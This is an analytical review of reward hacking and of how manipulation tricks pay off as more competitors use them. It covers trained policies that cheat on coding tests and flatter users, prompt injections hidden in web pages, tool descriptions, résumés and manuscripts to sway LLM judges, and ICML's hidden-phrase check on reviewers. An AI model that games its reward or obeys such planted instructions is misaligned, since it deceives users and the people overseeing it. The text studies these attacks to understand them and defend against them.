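|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to users who reject a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did this with little loss of usefulness. The policy scored 78.6 for helpfulness, compared with 79.2 under the ordinary reward model, and solved slightly more coding problems. It still cheated on tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

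Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks rewards continuously. But the Auditor was frozen too, so its advantage must come from something else, perhaps its access to the reward model's internal activity. When real and exploitative answers earned about the same reward, the Auditor gave the real ones an average probability of being real of 0.89, and the exploitative ones 0.21.

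The first stage offers some evidence about patching speed. The Auditor worked best when it updated once for every five Hacker updates. The later policy then cheated on 18.4% of coding tests, compared with 24.1% when the Auditor updated once for every three Hacker updates and 22.2% when it updated once for every ten. An Auditor that improves too quickly gives the Hacker little to learn from, so the Hacker stops producing useful examples, while one that improves too slowly misses new tricks. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a similar precaution, in which the detector stops learning when it becomes too strong and resumes when the policy has caught up.

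The Auditor normally trained on a store of 1,000 past outputs that had been hard for it to detect. With a store of only 250, cheating on the coding tests rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. This fits the concern that a judge retrained only on recent answers may stop detecting a trick once it has become rare.

Training the Hacker only to cheat on coding also raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and this transfer sped up once it had little more to gain from cheating on code. The defence transferred less well. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating on coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%.

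### Judge and policy converging on a disguised trick

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that learn from each other can settle on shared shortcuts rather than quality, including a disguised version of the original trick. The judge's scores would then look good, and further updates would not help, because the judge would learn from answers it had already misjudged.

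They cite indirect evidence from URPO, a method in which one model both writes answers and grades them. Rewards generated only by the model often failed to make it a reliable judge, and it still needed human preference data. This supports keeping an outside measure of quality during training, but it does not show a judge and a policy converging on a disguised trick.

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) models a related danger mathematically. An agent draws on a bank of written skills, and developers keep the skills that help the current agent most. The agent can respond to a skill's meaning or its wording. The model assumes that this selection makes the wording more prominent, so the agent comes to rely on wording too. Rewriting the skills without changing their meaning then makes the agent worse. The model contains no judge, but it suggests testing whether rewording a policy's answers,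 without changing their content, shifts an updated judge's grades more than the original judge's.

The disguised loopholes that Liu and colleagues found are closer to what the warning describes, since the policy learned to sound compliant as the rules accumulated. But the scoring model stayed fixed while the policy learned. It is therefore plausible that a judge and a policy could converge, but no experiment has clearly demonstrated it. The practical precaution is to include information that the policy cannot influence, such as human preferences or verified answers, whenever the judge is updated.

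### How common the tricks were during training

Few of these experiments tracked how common a particular trick was over time. Kenton and colleagues did so for imitation of the judge and the critic, but they give figures only for the baseline, in which neither the judge nor its evidence changed. Li and colleagues tracked the combined rate of several hacking patterns, so one trick could have replaced another without changing the total. Beigi and colleagues tracked the share of outputs that had high rewards but whose internal representations resembled those of exploits. This share grew to 26% for sycophancy, 40% for excessive length and 42% for cheating on coding tests. But they used final rates to compare defences.

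Liu and colleagues kept a running count of loopholes, which shows how often the policy found a new one but not how many plans used each loophole. *Rubric Dropout* measures how often the training judge gave undeserved credit, whatever the cause. *Cooper* tracks rewards and accuracy, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* compares benchmark scores after rounds of updating.

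The training runs show that changing the rules can reduce a trick's payoff and that policies sometimes respond with new or better-hidden tricks. None of the runs varied the share of answers that used a trick and measured how the judge or its developer responded. Whether a trick loses its payoff sooner because more answers use it is untested outside the patch arena, where the procedure guaranteed that result.

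## Experiments that vary how many competitors use the trick

The closest tests of how a trick's payoff changes with the share of competitors using it come from LLM search engines, where web pages and product listings compete instead of policies. These engines retrieve several pages, read them together, and write an answer that recommends or cites some of them. Researchers can vary how many of those pages use a trick while keeping the LLM the same, which is the kind of control Brisson asks for.

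An engine that reads all the pages at once resembles a listwise judge, which ranks a whole group of answers together. Its behaviour is some guide to training with a listwise judge, but not to training with a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately. Findings about competitors refraining from a trick apply only to deployed competitors, whose owners can choose whether to use it.

### Four listings and a rising number of manipulators

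Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) ran the first test of this kind in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They built pages for invented cameras and books, then asked two LLM search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to recommend a product. Some pages contained instructions, invisible to human visitors, for the LLM to favour the page's product over the others.

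In a simple case with two comparable cameras, the attack made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend one as the other. Bing had always recommended both cameras before the attack, so the attack could not raise the promoted camera's own rate and gave it an advantage only by making Bing recommend the rival less often.

In the main experiment, the researchers increased the number of attackers among four competing listings. Direct attacks on Bing succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. A listing's owner could improve its position by attacking, no matter how many others already were. But recommendation rates fell as more listings attacked, and all the owners ended up worse off than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

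The raw payoff therefore fell as the trick spread, while the incentive to use it remained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the pairwise calculation, one arose only if the trick had some outside drawback, but none is needed here because a search engine can recommend fewer products in total. The loss may be specific to tricks like this one, in which each page demands to be the only recommendation and an LLM cannot obey them all. Pages that all praise themselves need not conflict in this way.

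In a further test, invented cameras competed with real ones from established brands. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without the attack and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. The published search request names three real cameras and four invented ones, which is consistent with three of the four invented cameras using the attack. If the figures come from that set-up, the invented camera without the attack was recommended 34.0% of the time while the other three used it, about 25 percentage points less than they were.

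The general pattern held with another mode of Bing, five listings instead of four, and differently worded requests. Its severity varied between LLMs. In the tests with books on Perplexity, when an LLM recommended only one book, that book nearly always used the trick.

The search engines tested were early 2024 versions, and Microsoft built more protections in response to the findings. The requests also told the engines to search the researchers' own website, which ordinary users would not do. The results are better evidence of how LLMs can treat competing manipulators than of how often manipulation works on current search engines.

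### When the judge turns to an abstainer

The same researchers came closer to finding a vanishing payoff when they tested plugins, which are outside tools that an LLM can call. The plugins were several news tools that each drew on one outlet and a neutral tool that combined many outlets. In the attacks, a tool's description made exaggerated claims about its own merits or its rivals' misconduct.

Claude 3 Opus chose the neutral tool by default, but a single attacking tool could override that choice. Once several tools attacked, Claude went back to the neutral tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool, so the other tools always stood to gain from attacking, although it chose each of them less often as more of them attacked.

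With Claude as the judge, the trick became less effective as more competitors used it (negative frequency dependence), even though nobody had changed the judge. The attackers still had little reason to stop, because Claude preferred the neutral tool anyway, and a single-outlet tool that stopped attacking would probably still have lost to it. The neutral tool also offered something different from the others, so it was not simply a tool of equal quality that didn't use the trick.

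If a listwise judge in training rejected a whole group of answers once several of them contained a trick, the policy would learn nothing from that group. If the judge instead rewarded an answer without the trick, training would make such answers more likely, and the trick might stop spreading. Nestaas and colleagues observed both responses, sometimes from the same LLM.

### Why the average gain falls to zero

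*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested milder techniques, such as rewriting a page in an authoritative tone, adding statistics or quotations, and placing a summary for LLMs at the top. Some of these could also help human readers, so not all of them are strictly tricks. It measured how many places earlier the LLM cited a page after the change.

Most techniques did little even when only one competitor used them. With GPT-4o mini as the engine, only three combinations of technique and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The most successful technique was the summary, which moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average. It left 61% of products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. Placing an unchanged product first in the material that the LLM read moved it up by 2.77 places.

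Puerto and colleagues then raised the share of competing products using the same technique from 10% to 100%. They tested the summary and a combination of rewrites on retail products and video games. The adopters' average gain fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption. The researchers conclude that the competition is zero-sum and that early adopters lose their advantage over time.

But the zero at full adoption follows from measuring gains as changes in rank. When one product moves up a place, another has to move down, so the average change across all ten products is zero. (This assumes that the LLM ranks the same number of products each time and that the unranked ones share a fixed place.) Once all ten adopt the technique, their average gain must be zero, even if the technique still influences the LLM as much as before.

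The same reasoning gives the abstainers' losses. If a share *α* of the products adopts and gains *g* places on average, the rest must lose *αg*/(1 − *α*) places. The gap between the two groups is

*g*/(1 − *α*).

When only one of ten products adopts the trick and it gains 0.36 places, the gap is 0.4. The following table shows what would happen if the gap stayed at 0.4 no matter how many products adopted the trick. These are calculations, not results from the benchmark.

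| Adopters out of ten | Adopters' average gain | Abstainers' average gain | What another product would gain by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | none left | none left |

A technique that stayed equally effective would thus produce the steady fall to zero in adopters' average gain that Puerto and colleagues found. The last abstainer would still have as much reason to join as the first adopter had. If the LLM had started to discount the summaries, so that the gap was only 0.2 with five adopters, their average gain would have been 0.10 instead of 0.20. Results for abstainers would make the two cases easier to distinguish, but the researchers report gains only for adopters. Their curve is evidence that adopters dilute one another's gains, but it doesn't show that abstaining is safe.

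A measure based on rank also cannot show a collective loss, because some product always comes first, even if the LLM has become less likely to recommend any of them. This may partly explain why Puerto and colleagues found a zero-sum contest while Nestaas and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma.

### How untouched pages fare

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with competitors that don't use the trick. They had an LLM answer each of 1,000 questions from five web pages. They then measured how much of the answer the LLM credited to one target page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. If all five pages got equal credit, each would score 20 points.

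The researchers rewrote between zero and four of the four other pages, so adoption among the five pages ranged from 0% to 80% before any change to the target page. They rewrote some rivals with random combinations of techniques, some by adding quotations, and some by following the rules of an earlier system, AutoGEO. They then either left the target alone or rewrote it with one of many methods. The table gives some of the target's scores with gpt-oss-120b as the engine.

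| What the target page did | Score with no optimized rivals | Average score across all five adoption rates | Lead over an untouched page, no optimized rivals | Lead over an untouched page, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 18.0 | – | – |
| Added quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Added statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Cut unnecessary words | 23.4 | 21.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
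| AutoGEO | 27.2 | 24.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| AgenticGEO, another automated system | 28.0 | 25.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Competitor-aware method | 32.6 | 29.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

Sourirajan and colleagues report that pages using a single technique score below the unoptimized baseline when all four rivals optimize. That baseline is the score of an unoptimized page among unoptimized rivals, so the result doesn't show that using the technique is worse than doing nothing when rivals optimize. An unoptimized page also loses ground as more rivals optimize. Its average score of 18.0 includes the easy case with no optimized rivals, and if its decline was steady, it scored about 16 against four optimized ones.

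A score below 20 is also unsurprising. The five pages divide a roughly fixed total, so a page that uses one weak technique against several stronger ones is likely to get less than an equal share. An untouched page that faces the same rivals is a more useful baseline, and every method in the experiment beat it on average with this engine. Adding opposing viewpoints lowered the page's score when no rivals optimized but raised it on average across the adoption rates.

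The incentive was less stable with Llama 3.3 as the engine. With competition, the lead of the competitor-aware method over an untouched page shrank from 9.4 points to 6.7, and AgenticGEO's shrank from 6.6 to 4.5. Added quotations kept their lead of 2.4. Rarer vocabulary and technical terms did worse than leaving the page alone, with or without competition. Competition therefore reduced the advantage of some methods, but the methods that had worked without it still did better than leaving the page alone.

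These averages combine low and high adoption rates, so they could hide a sharper change at high adoption. They also average across pages, so an individual page could still lose by using a method that works for most other pages.

### Does crowding reward a better trick?

The competitor-aware method is relevant to escalation. A small language model reads the question and all five pages, then chooses a combination of 15 rewriting techniques for a larger model to apply. The researchers trained the small model on the results of a search through many combinations. They did not give it the number of rivals that had optimized, so it had to infer this from the rivals' text.

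The competitor-aware method's score fell by 11.4% as adoption rose from 0% to 80%. Sourirajan and colleagues describe this as the slowest decline of any method and attribute it to a shift towards techniques that rivals had not already used. Their averages suggest that some weaker techniques declined no faster. An authoritative tone scored 21.0 without optimized rivals and 20.2 on average across adoption levels, a difference of about 4%. If the decline was steady, the total drop over the full range was about 8%. The competitor-aware method is more notable for its high starting score than for its slow decline.

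An owner who used a single technique could therefore gain a lot by moving to a more elaborate method. If crowding itself drives escalation, the gain from upgrading should grow as more rivals optimize. With gpt-oss-120b, the method's lead over AgenticGEO was 4.7 points both without optimized rivals and when averaged across the adoption rates. With Llama, the lead fell from 2.8 to 2.3 points. The reward for a better trick persisted under competition but did not clearly increase, whereas in the mimicry calculation crowding made a closer copy more valuable.

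Only the target page used the new method, and its rivals did not respond, so the experiment covers one step of an arms race. If all five pages used the method, their average score would have to return to about 20, and a page would need an even better method to score higher.

That step could make the information worse for readers. On a scale of 1 to 10, an LLM judge rated untouched pages 8.3 for faithfulness to the original page and pages rewritten by the competitor-aware method 4.9. It rated the rewritten pages higher for covering the key points, at 7.5 compared with 6.6. Sourirajan and colleagues note that the faithfulness score cannot distinguish an invented claim from a true addition, so the rewrites may not be as bad as the drop suggests. They told the rewriting model not to invent quotations or figures.

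### Reaching the judge in the first place

All of these experiments concern pages the LLM has already received. On the open web, a page must first get through a retrieval system that picks a few candidates from many thousands. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of these techniques published up to July 2026 and concludes that multi-attacker experiments show interference between pages after retrieval, not an equilibrium of the whole web.

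Losses in retrieval can limit how widely a trick spreads. In SAGEO Arena, a benchmark that Martinez describes, rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to appear in the final answer. So a technique that works on the LLM may be a poor choice for an owner whose page has yet to be found. If success with the LLM brings less benefit as more pages compete for it, while the loss in retrieval stays the same, the trick could stop spreading before everyone uses it. This limit doesn't apply to samples in training, because the judge grades every one.

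The share of all pages that use a trick can also differ from the share among the pages an engine retrieves. If 10% of all pages use it, the five that an engine selects may include none or several, and owners who invest in tricks may also invest in reaching the top results. Martinez recommends testing several adoption rates, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measuring the effects on both changed and unchanged pages. A study that did this would avoid the main gap in C-SEO Bench.

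### Could competitors agree to abstain?

If everyone does worse when everyone attacks, content providers who compete repeatedly might hold back from attacking. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) uses a model with two providers to work out when they would.

In each round, the providers divide a market worth 1. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one succeeds, the attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to *β*, because the LLM's answers have become less useful. Otherwise they split the full market. With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.5, the payoffs to a provider are:

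| | Rival abstains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Attack | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Attacking gains a provider 0.30 if the other provider abstains and 0.14 if the other also attacks. The incentive falls as attacks become more common because the market shrinks, but it doesn't disappear, so in a single round both providers attack and get less than half of what they could have had.

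With repeated rounds, each provider can threaten to attack forever once the other has done so. Let *δ* be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Under this threat, abstaining is the better choice when

*δ* ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²),

which is about 0.54 in the example. Providers who value the next round at least that much have reason to abstain.

Hu also finds that a better defence can make attacks more attractive. Suppose *δ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.5 and an attack costs 0.05. If attacks always succeed, a provider is indifferent between attacking and abstaining. If a defence cuts the success rate to two-thirds, attacking becomes the better choice. Failed attacks do less damage to the market, so the threat of endless mutual attacks is a weaker deterrent. Abstaining becomes the better choice only if the success rate falls below one-third.

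This result depends heavily on how much the market shrinks, and there is little direct evidence about that. The refusals by Claude 3 Opus show that mutual attacks can reduce the number of recommendations, but not how many customers the sellers would lose. Hu also assumes that each provider can see whether the other attacked. Real owners see rankings and traffic, which change for many reasons, and Hu acknowledges that this would make restraint harder. Hidden text makes restraint harder still. A tacit truce is conceivable between two well-known sellers but much less likely among many anonymous pages.

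### Résumés written by the evaluating model

Job applicants also compete for a limited number of places. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether an LLM favours résumés that it wrote. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use, and had LLMs replace only the opening summary. Each LLM then compared its own summary with the human one for the same candidate.

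In a simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, the researchers took five candidates at a time and entered both versions of each résumé. The evaluating LLM shortlisted four of the ten. An unbiased evaluator would choose two of each version on average. Résumés with a summary the LLM had written were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

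If the 60% means that LLM versions were 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted as human ones, about 49% of the LLM versions and 31% of the human ones made the shortlist. The gap could be larger, because elsewhere Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a difference in percentage points.

Half of every pool in the simulation used the LLM, so it measures the payoff only at that share. Suppose each LLM version always counted for 1.6 times as much as a human one. By a rough calculation, a lone user among ten would then have about a 60% chance of getting one of the four places. If all ten used the LLM, each would have a 40% chance, the same as if nobody did. If nine used it, the one who didn't would have only a 26% chance. The calculation assumes that the evaluator's preference would not change as LLM-written summaries became common.

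The evaluators' preference for their own summaries remained after the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and sentence structure. The evaluators also tended to choose their own version when human raters had preferred the human one, so better writing does not fully explain the preference. However, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, so an applicant might benefit from using an LLM without knowing which one the employer uses.

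Xu and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping the comparisons the same. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced its bias from 82% to 61%. Combining its votes with those of two small models that had little bias reduced the bias to 30%.

### Ratings and redundant entrants

A leaderboard can reward a trick more or less as the mix of competitors changes, even if the judge's verdict on every pair stays the same. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins a comparison and fall when it loses. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that these ratings reflect average performance, so whatever is over-represented in the comparisons counts for more.

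In a simulation with redundant prompts, developers kept adding models that would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the new models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most. The specialization became stronger when the simulation also added the prompts that best separated the existing models.

Adding redundant models can have a similar effect. Suppose a model with a trick beats plain models 90% of the time, but loses 90% of the time to a careful model whose answers expose the trick. The careful and plain models are evenly matched. With one model of each kind, the careful one wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the one with the trick 50% and the plain one 30%. If seven more plain models enter, the model with the trick moves into first place because it faces more models it usually beats. It now wins 81% of its comparisons, and the careful one wins 54%.

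In this example, the payoff depends on which other models compete as well as on how many use the trick. A developer could exploit this by entering many near-copies of a model that a favoured entrant easily beats. This can change the ranking only if results are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) or otherwise depend on the opponent. If one model does better than another against every opponent, adding copies cannot give the weaker model the higher average win rate.

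Liu and colleagues propose ratings that treat identical entrants as one. They model evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts and two others choose models, then rate each model against the players' equilibrium choices. If model A enters once and model B nine times, a uniform starting point gives B 90% of the weight, while their starting point gives half to each. This prevents anyone from gaining by entering extra copies. The ratings are still computed from the judge's verdicts, so a model using a trick that beat every other entrant would come first under these ratings too.

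## Field data from hiring, peer review and leaderboards

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a brief cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave many workers a button that writes the letter. Two teams of economists have used the site's records to study what followed. Employers could change how they read the letters, so the results are more relevant to adaptive judges than to fixed ones.

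### A button that writes cover letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers 5.8 million bids for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. An AI tool for writing cover letters became available without notice, on a single day, to everyone whose membership cost at least $8.95 a month. Employers could not see who had access to the tool or which letters it had written.

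The researchers measured tailoring, meaning how closely the distinctive words in each letter matched those in the job post. Before the tool launched, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 17% better chance of winning the job. Tailoring usually meant that the worker had read the post, so it wasn't yet a trick. The tool let workers tailor letters without reading the post.

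Nearly two-thirds of the workers with access tried the tool, and it helped to write 16.8% of all letters after the launch. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most from access. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend.

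Employers' response to tailoring changed much more clearly. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop came in the first month and lasted until the end of the data. Employers were giving less credit for the same amount of tailoring. Cui and colleagues sorted letters into ten bands based on pre-launch levels of tailoring, and found that the advantage over the least tailored band had shrunk in each of the other nine. The weaker link therefore wasn't just a result of the tool pushing many letters past the point where more tailoring helps.

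The link to callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers may have recognized some of the AI-written letters, but they also gave less credit to workers who had apparently tailored their own. The same thing happens in the Bayesian dilution example, where fakers lower the rating of everyone who shows the signal. (Some of the other letters may have come from ChatGPT, which the site's records would not reveal.)

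The response to tailoring fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before the launch, compared with 29% among those who had not. Employers also began to rely more on workers' records. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The researchers found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed or workers' pay.

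A rough calculation suggests that the incentive to use the tool shrank but did not quite disappear at the callback stage. If employers had responded to tailoring as they did before the launch, the extra tailoring from the tool would have been associated with a callback rate about 0.67 percentage points higher, on a base of 7.4%. With employers' weaker response to AI-written letters after the launch, the figure is 0.20 points. These estimates are based on correlations, so they may partly reflect other things employers cared about that went along with tailoring.

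It is less clear whether employers reacted to the tool's share of letters. That share jumped only once, from zero to about 17%, so the data can't be used to trace how the payoff changes as the share changes. Employers might have noticed a sudden increase in well-matched letters, or they might have heard about AI writing tools, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the launch. Brisson's distinction between being common and being new applies here, and the effects of the two can't be separated with data from a single launch.

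### What employers stopped paying for

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the same site over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker understood the task. The grades gave each proposal a score from 0 to 18, with the criteria about customization counting double. They also measured effort by how long each worker took between opening a job post and applying.

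| Measured | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score, proposals written with the site's tool | – | 11.9 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. The score was therefore a rough sign of something employers wanted. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer got lower scores. By 2024, scores no longer predicted five-star work, although this result is based on 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period.

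Employers adjusted, and the effect of one extra point on a proposal's chance of success fell by almost two-thirds. The dollar figures in the table are per standard deviation. They fell less, by 42%, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. The greater spread also shows that employers could still tell proposals apart. They adjusted because they had less reason to care about the differences, not because all proposals had come to look alike.

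The decline began before the site launched its tool. Until late 2022, a proposal that scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of success. That advantage started to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the tool launched. Cui and colleagues' data begin in January 2023, so their 52% figure may leave out the first part of the decline.

Galdin and Silbert's grading model also provides an accidental comparison between a fixed judge and an adaptive one. The researchers wanted a constant measure of customization, so the model applied the same rubric to old and new proposals. Proposals written with the tool scored more than twice the old average, while employers were learning to discount customization. A company that screened applicants with that rubric would have kept rewarding customization after it stopped predicting good work.

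### What the economists simulated

Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without informative proposals, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market that they fitted only to data from before ChatGPT, and are not measurements.

In the model, each worker has an ability and a minimum cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is less of a burden for abler workers, so they write better proposals on average, and employers infer ability from the quality of the proposals. In a simulation without proposals, employers see only prices and background facts such as reputation and country.

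Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs and cannot easily compete on price. Those in the top fifth for both ability and cost suffer most, and their chance of being hired falls by 24%. Average pay falls by 5% and workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%. Employers are about as well off as before, because they hire less able workers but pay them less.

The model infers "ability" from prices and effort, not from a test. The simulation also assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, but their measured response to proposals in 2024 was only weaker, not absent. It therefore shows the end of a change that was only partly complete on the site. It also leaves out other changes that came with LLMs, such as the rise in average applications per job from 29 to 63.

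The two studies suggest different things about whether reputation can replace the lost signal. Cui and colleagues found that employers turned to reputation and that the market kept filling jobs at the same rate. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other background facts explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If so, employers may have switched to a signal that is hard to fake but not very informative. Stable completion rates don't rule this out, because a less able worker may complete a job but do it less well. A switch to reputation would also hurt newcomers, who have no record.

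### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have long hidden keywords in their résumés, in white or tiny letters that software reads but people overlook. Fortune (2024) reports that an executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup told the *Washington Post* that this works, though not as reliably as applicants hope. Now that LLMs screen résumés, applicants can also hide instructions for the model to recommend them.

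The best count comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, the earliest from 2019. A program looked for text that was very small or nearly the same colour as its background. GPT-5 then judged whether the hidden passages were manipulation attempts or formatting accidents. The system flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

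Over 90% of these résumés hid skills, experience or other job-related text rather than instructions. Most of the hidden text was keyword stuffing, an old trick that would also work on simpler software. General-purpose detectors, which look for suspicious commands, performed poorly on these résumés because a hidden list of programming languages looks like any other. Hidden instructions to a model appeared in about one in 900 résumés in the more recent of the two collections and one in 2,600 in the other.

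The researchers call 1% a lower bound, but the true rate could also be lower, because their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this system and a second detector had passed, and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among the passed résumés, so the two detectors could have missed as many as 1,800 or so, more than the roughly 720 they had probably caught.

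Companies' own figures vary widely. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The company told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably a single-digit percentage, and the hiring platform Greenhouse put its own at 1%. Some of the gap could come from counting all hidden text rather than only deliberate manipulation, but not all of it, because only about 2% of the hireEZ résumés contained anything suspicious enough to reach the second stage of checking.

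In the longer-running hireEZ collection, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The more recent collection shows a similar decline, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more afraid of getting caught, so the decline may not mean that the trick lost its payoff as it spread.

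Crowding is an unlikely cause. If 1.2% of applicants used the trick, a pool of 50 would contain fewer than one user on average, so users would seldom have competed with one another. A reaction by employers is more plausible, but the data contain no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the hidden text on live systems. These résumés therefore can't show whether the trick ever worked, whether it stopped working or how applicants who didn't use it fared. The earlier hiring simulation by Xu and colleagues did measure who made the shortlist, but only with one share of applicants using the trick.

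The same data can look much more alarming when reported as counts. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article for Duke University, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share fell because the total number of résumés grew even faster. The number matters to a company that has to deal with each case, but frequency dependence concerns the share. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text, so the share of detected cases is not quite the share of people who chose to cheat.

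HireEZ uses both detectors, and people make its final screening decisions. The risk of rejection may deter applicants from hiding text, but that risk varies widely between recruiters. HRreview describes one recruiter who rejects every application with hidden text and another who phoned the applicant and laughed about it. The second said that some managers regard the trick as a sign of original thinking.

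### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Researchers have also hidden instructions in their papers for the LLMs that some peer reviewers secretly use. After *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice in July 2025, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases on arXiv, a preprint site where researchers post papers before formal publication. Lin found 18 papers with hidden instructions. Most contained only a request for a favourable review or acceptance, but three specified in detail which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing.

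Several papers used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the trick from one another. Some authors admitted that it was inappropriate, while others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects that defence because a trap could have used any odd instruction, but the ones in these papers all benefited the author.

Eighteen papers are weak evidence of how common the practice was, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The search could therefore find only instructions that authors had forgotten or not bothered to delete.

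The payoff from hiding instructions in a paper depends on how many reviewers use LLMs. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated. In an experiment that Lin cites, inserted text raised an LLM's average rating from 5.34 to 7.99. If a fifth of reviews came from LLMs that all responded this strongly, a hidden instruction would raise a paper's average score by a little over half a point. That gain would grow as more reviewers used LLMs, even if no more authors used the trick.

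The gain may also be zero. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in real papers and could not show that it helped, because the LLM already rated the paper very highly without it. As in training, a trick gains little when the judge already approves nearly everything.

The organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) have since used the technique themselves to detect LLM use by reviewers, as they describe in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. In every submitted paper, they hid an instruction for any LLM to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They then searched for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and found them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. People checked every case by hand, and the conference rejected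 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, despite months of publicity about hidden text. This is some of the best field evidence that a trick can keep working on the judge itself after becoming well known, though adding a phrase to a review is a smaller request than changing its verdict. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly catches careless reviewers, who paste in the paper and copy out the result.

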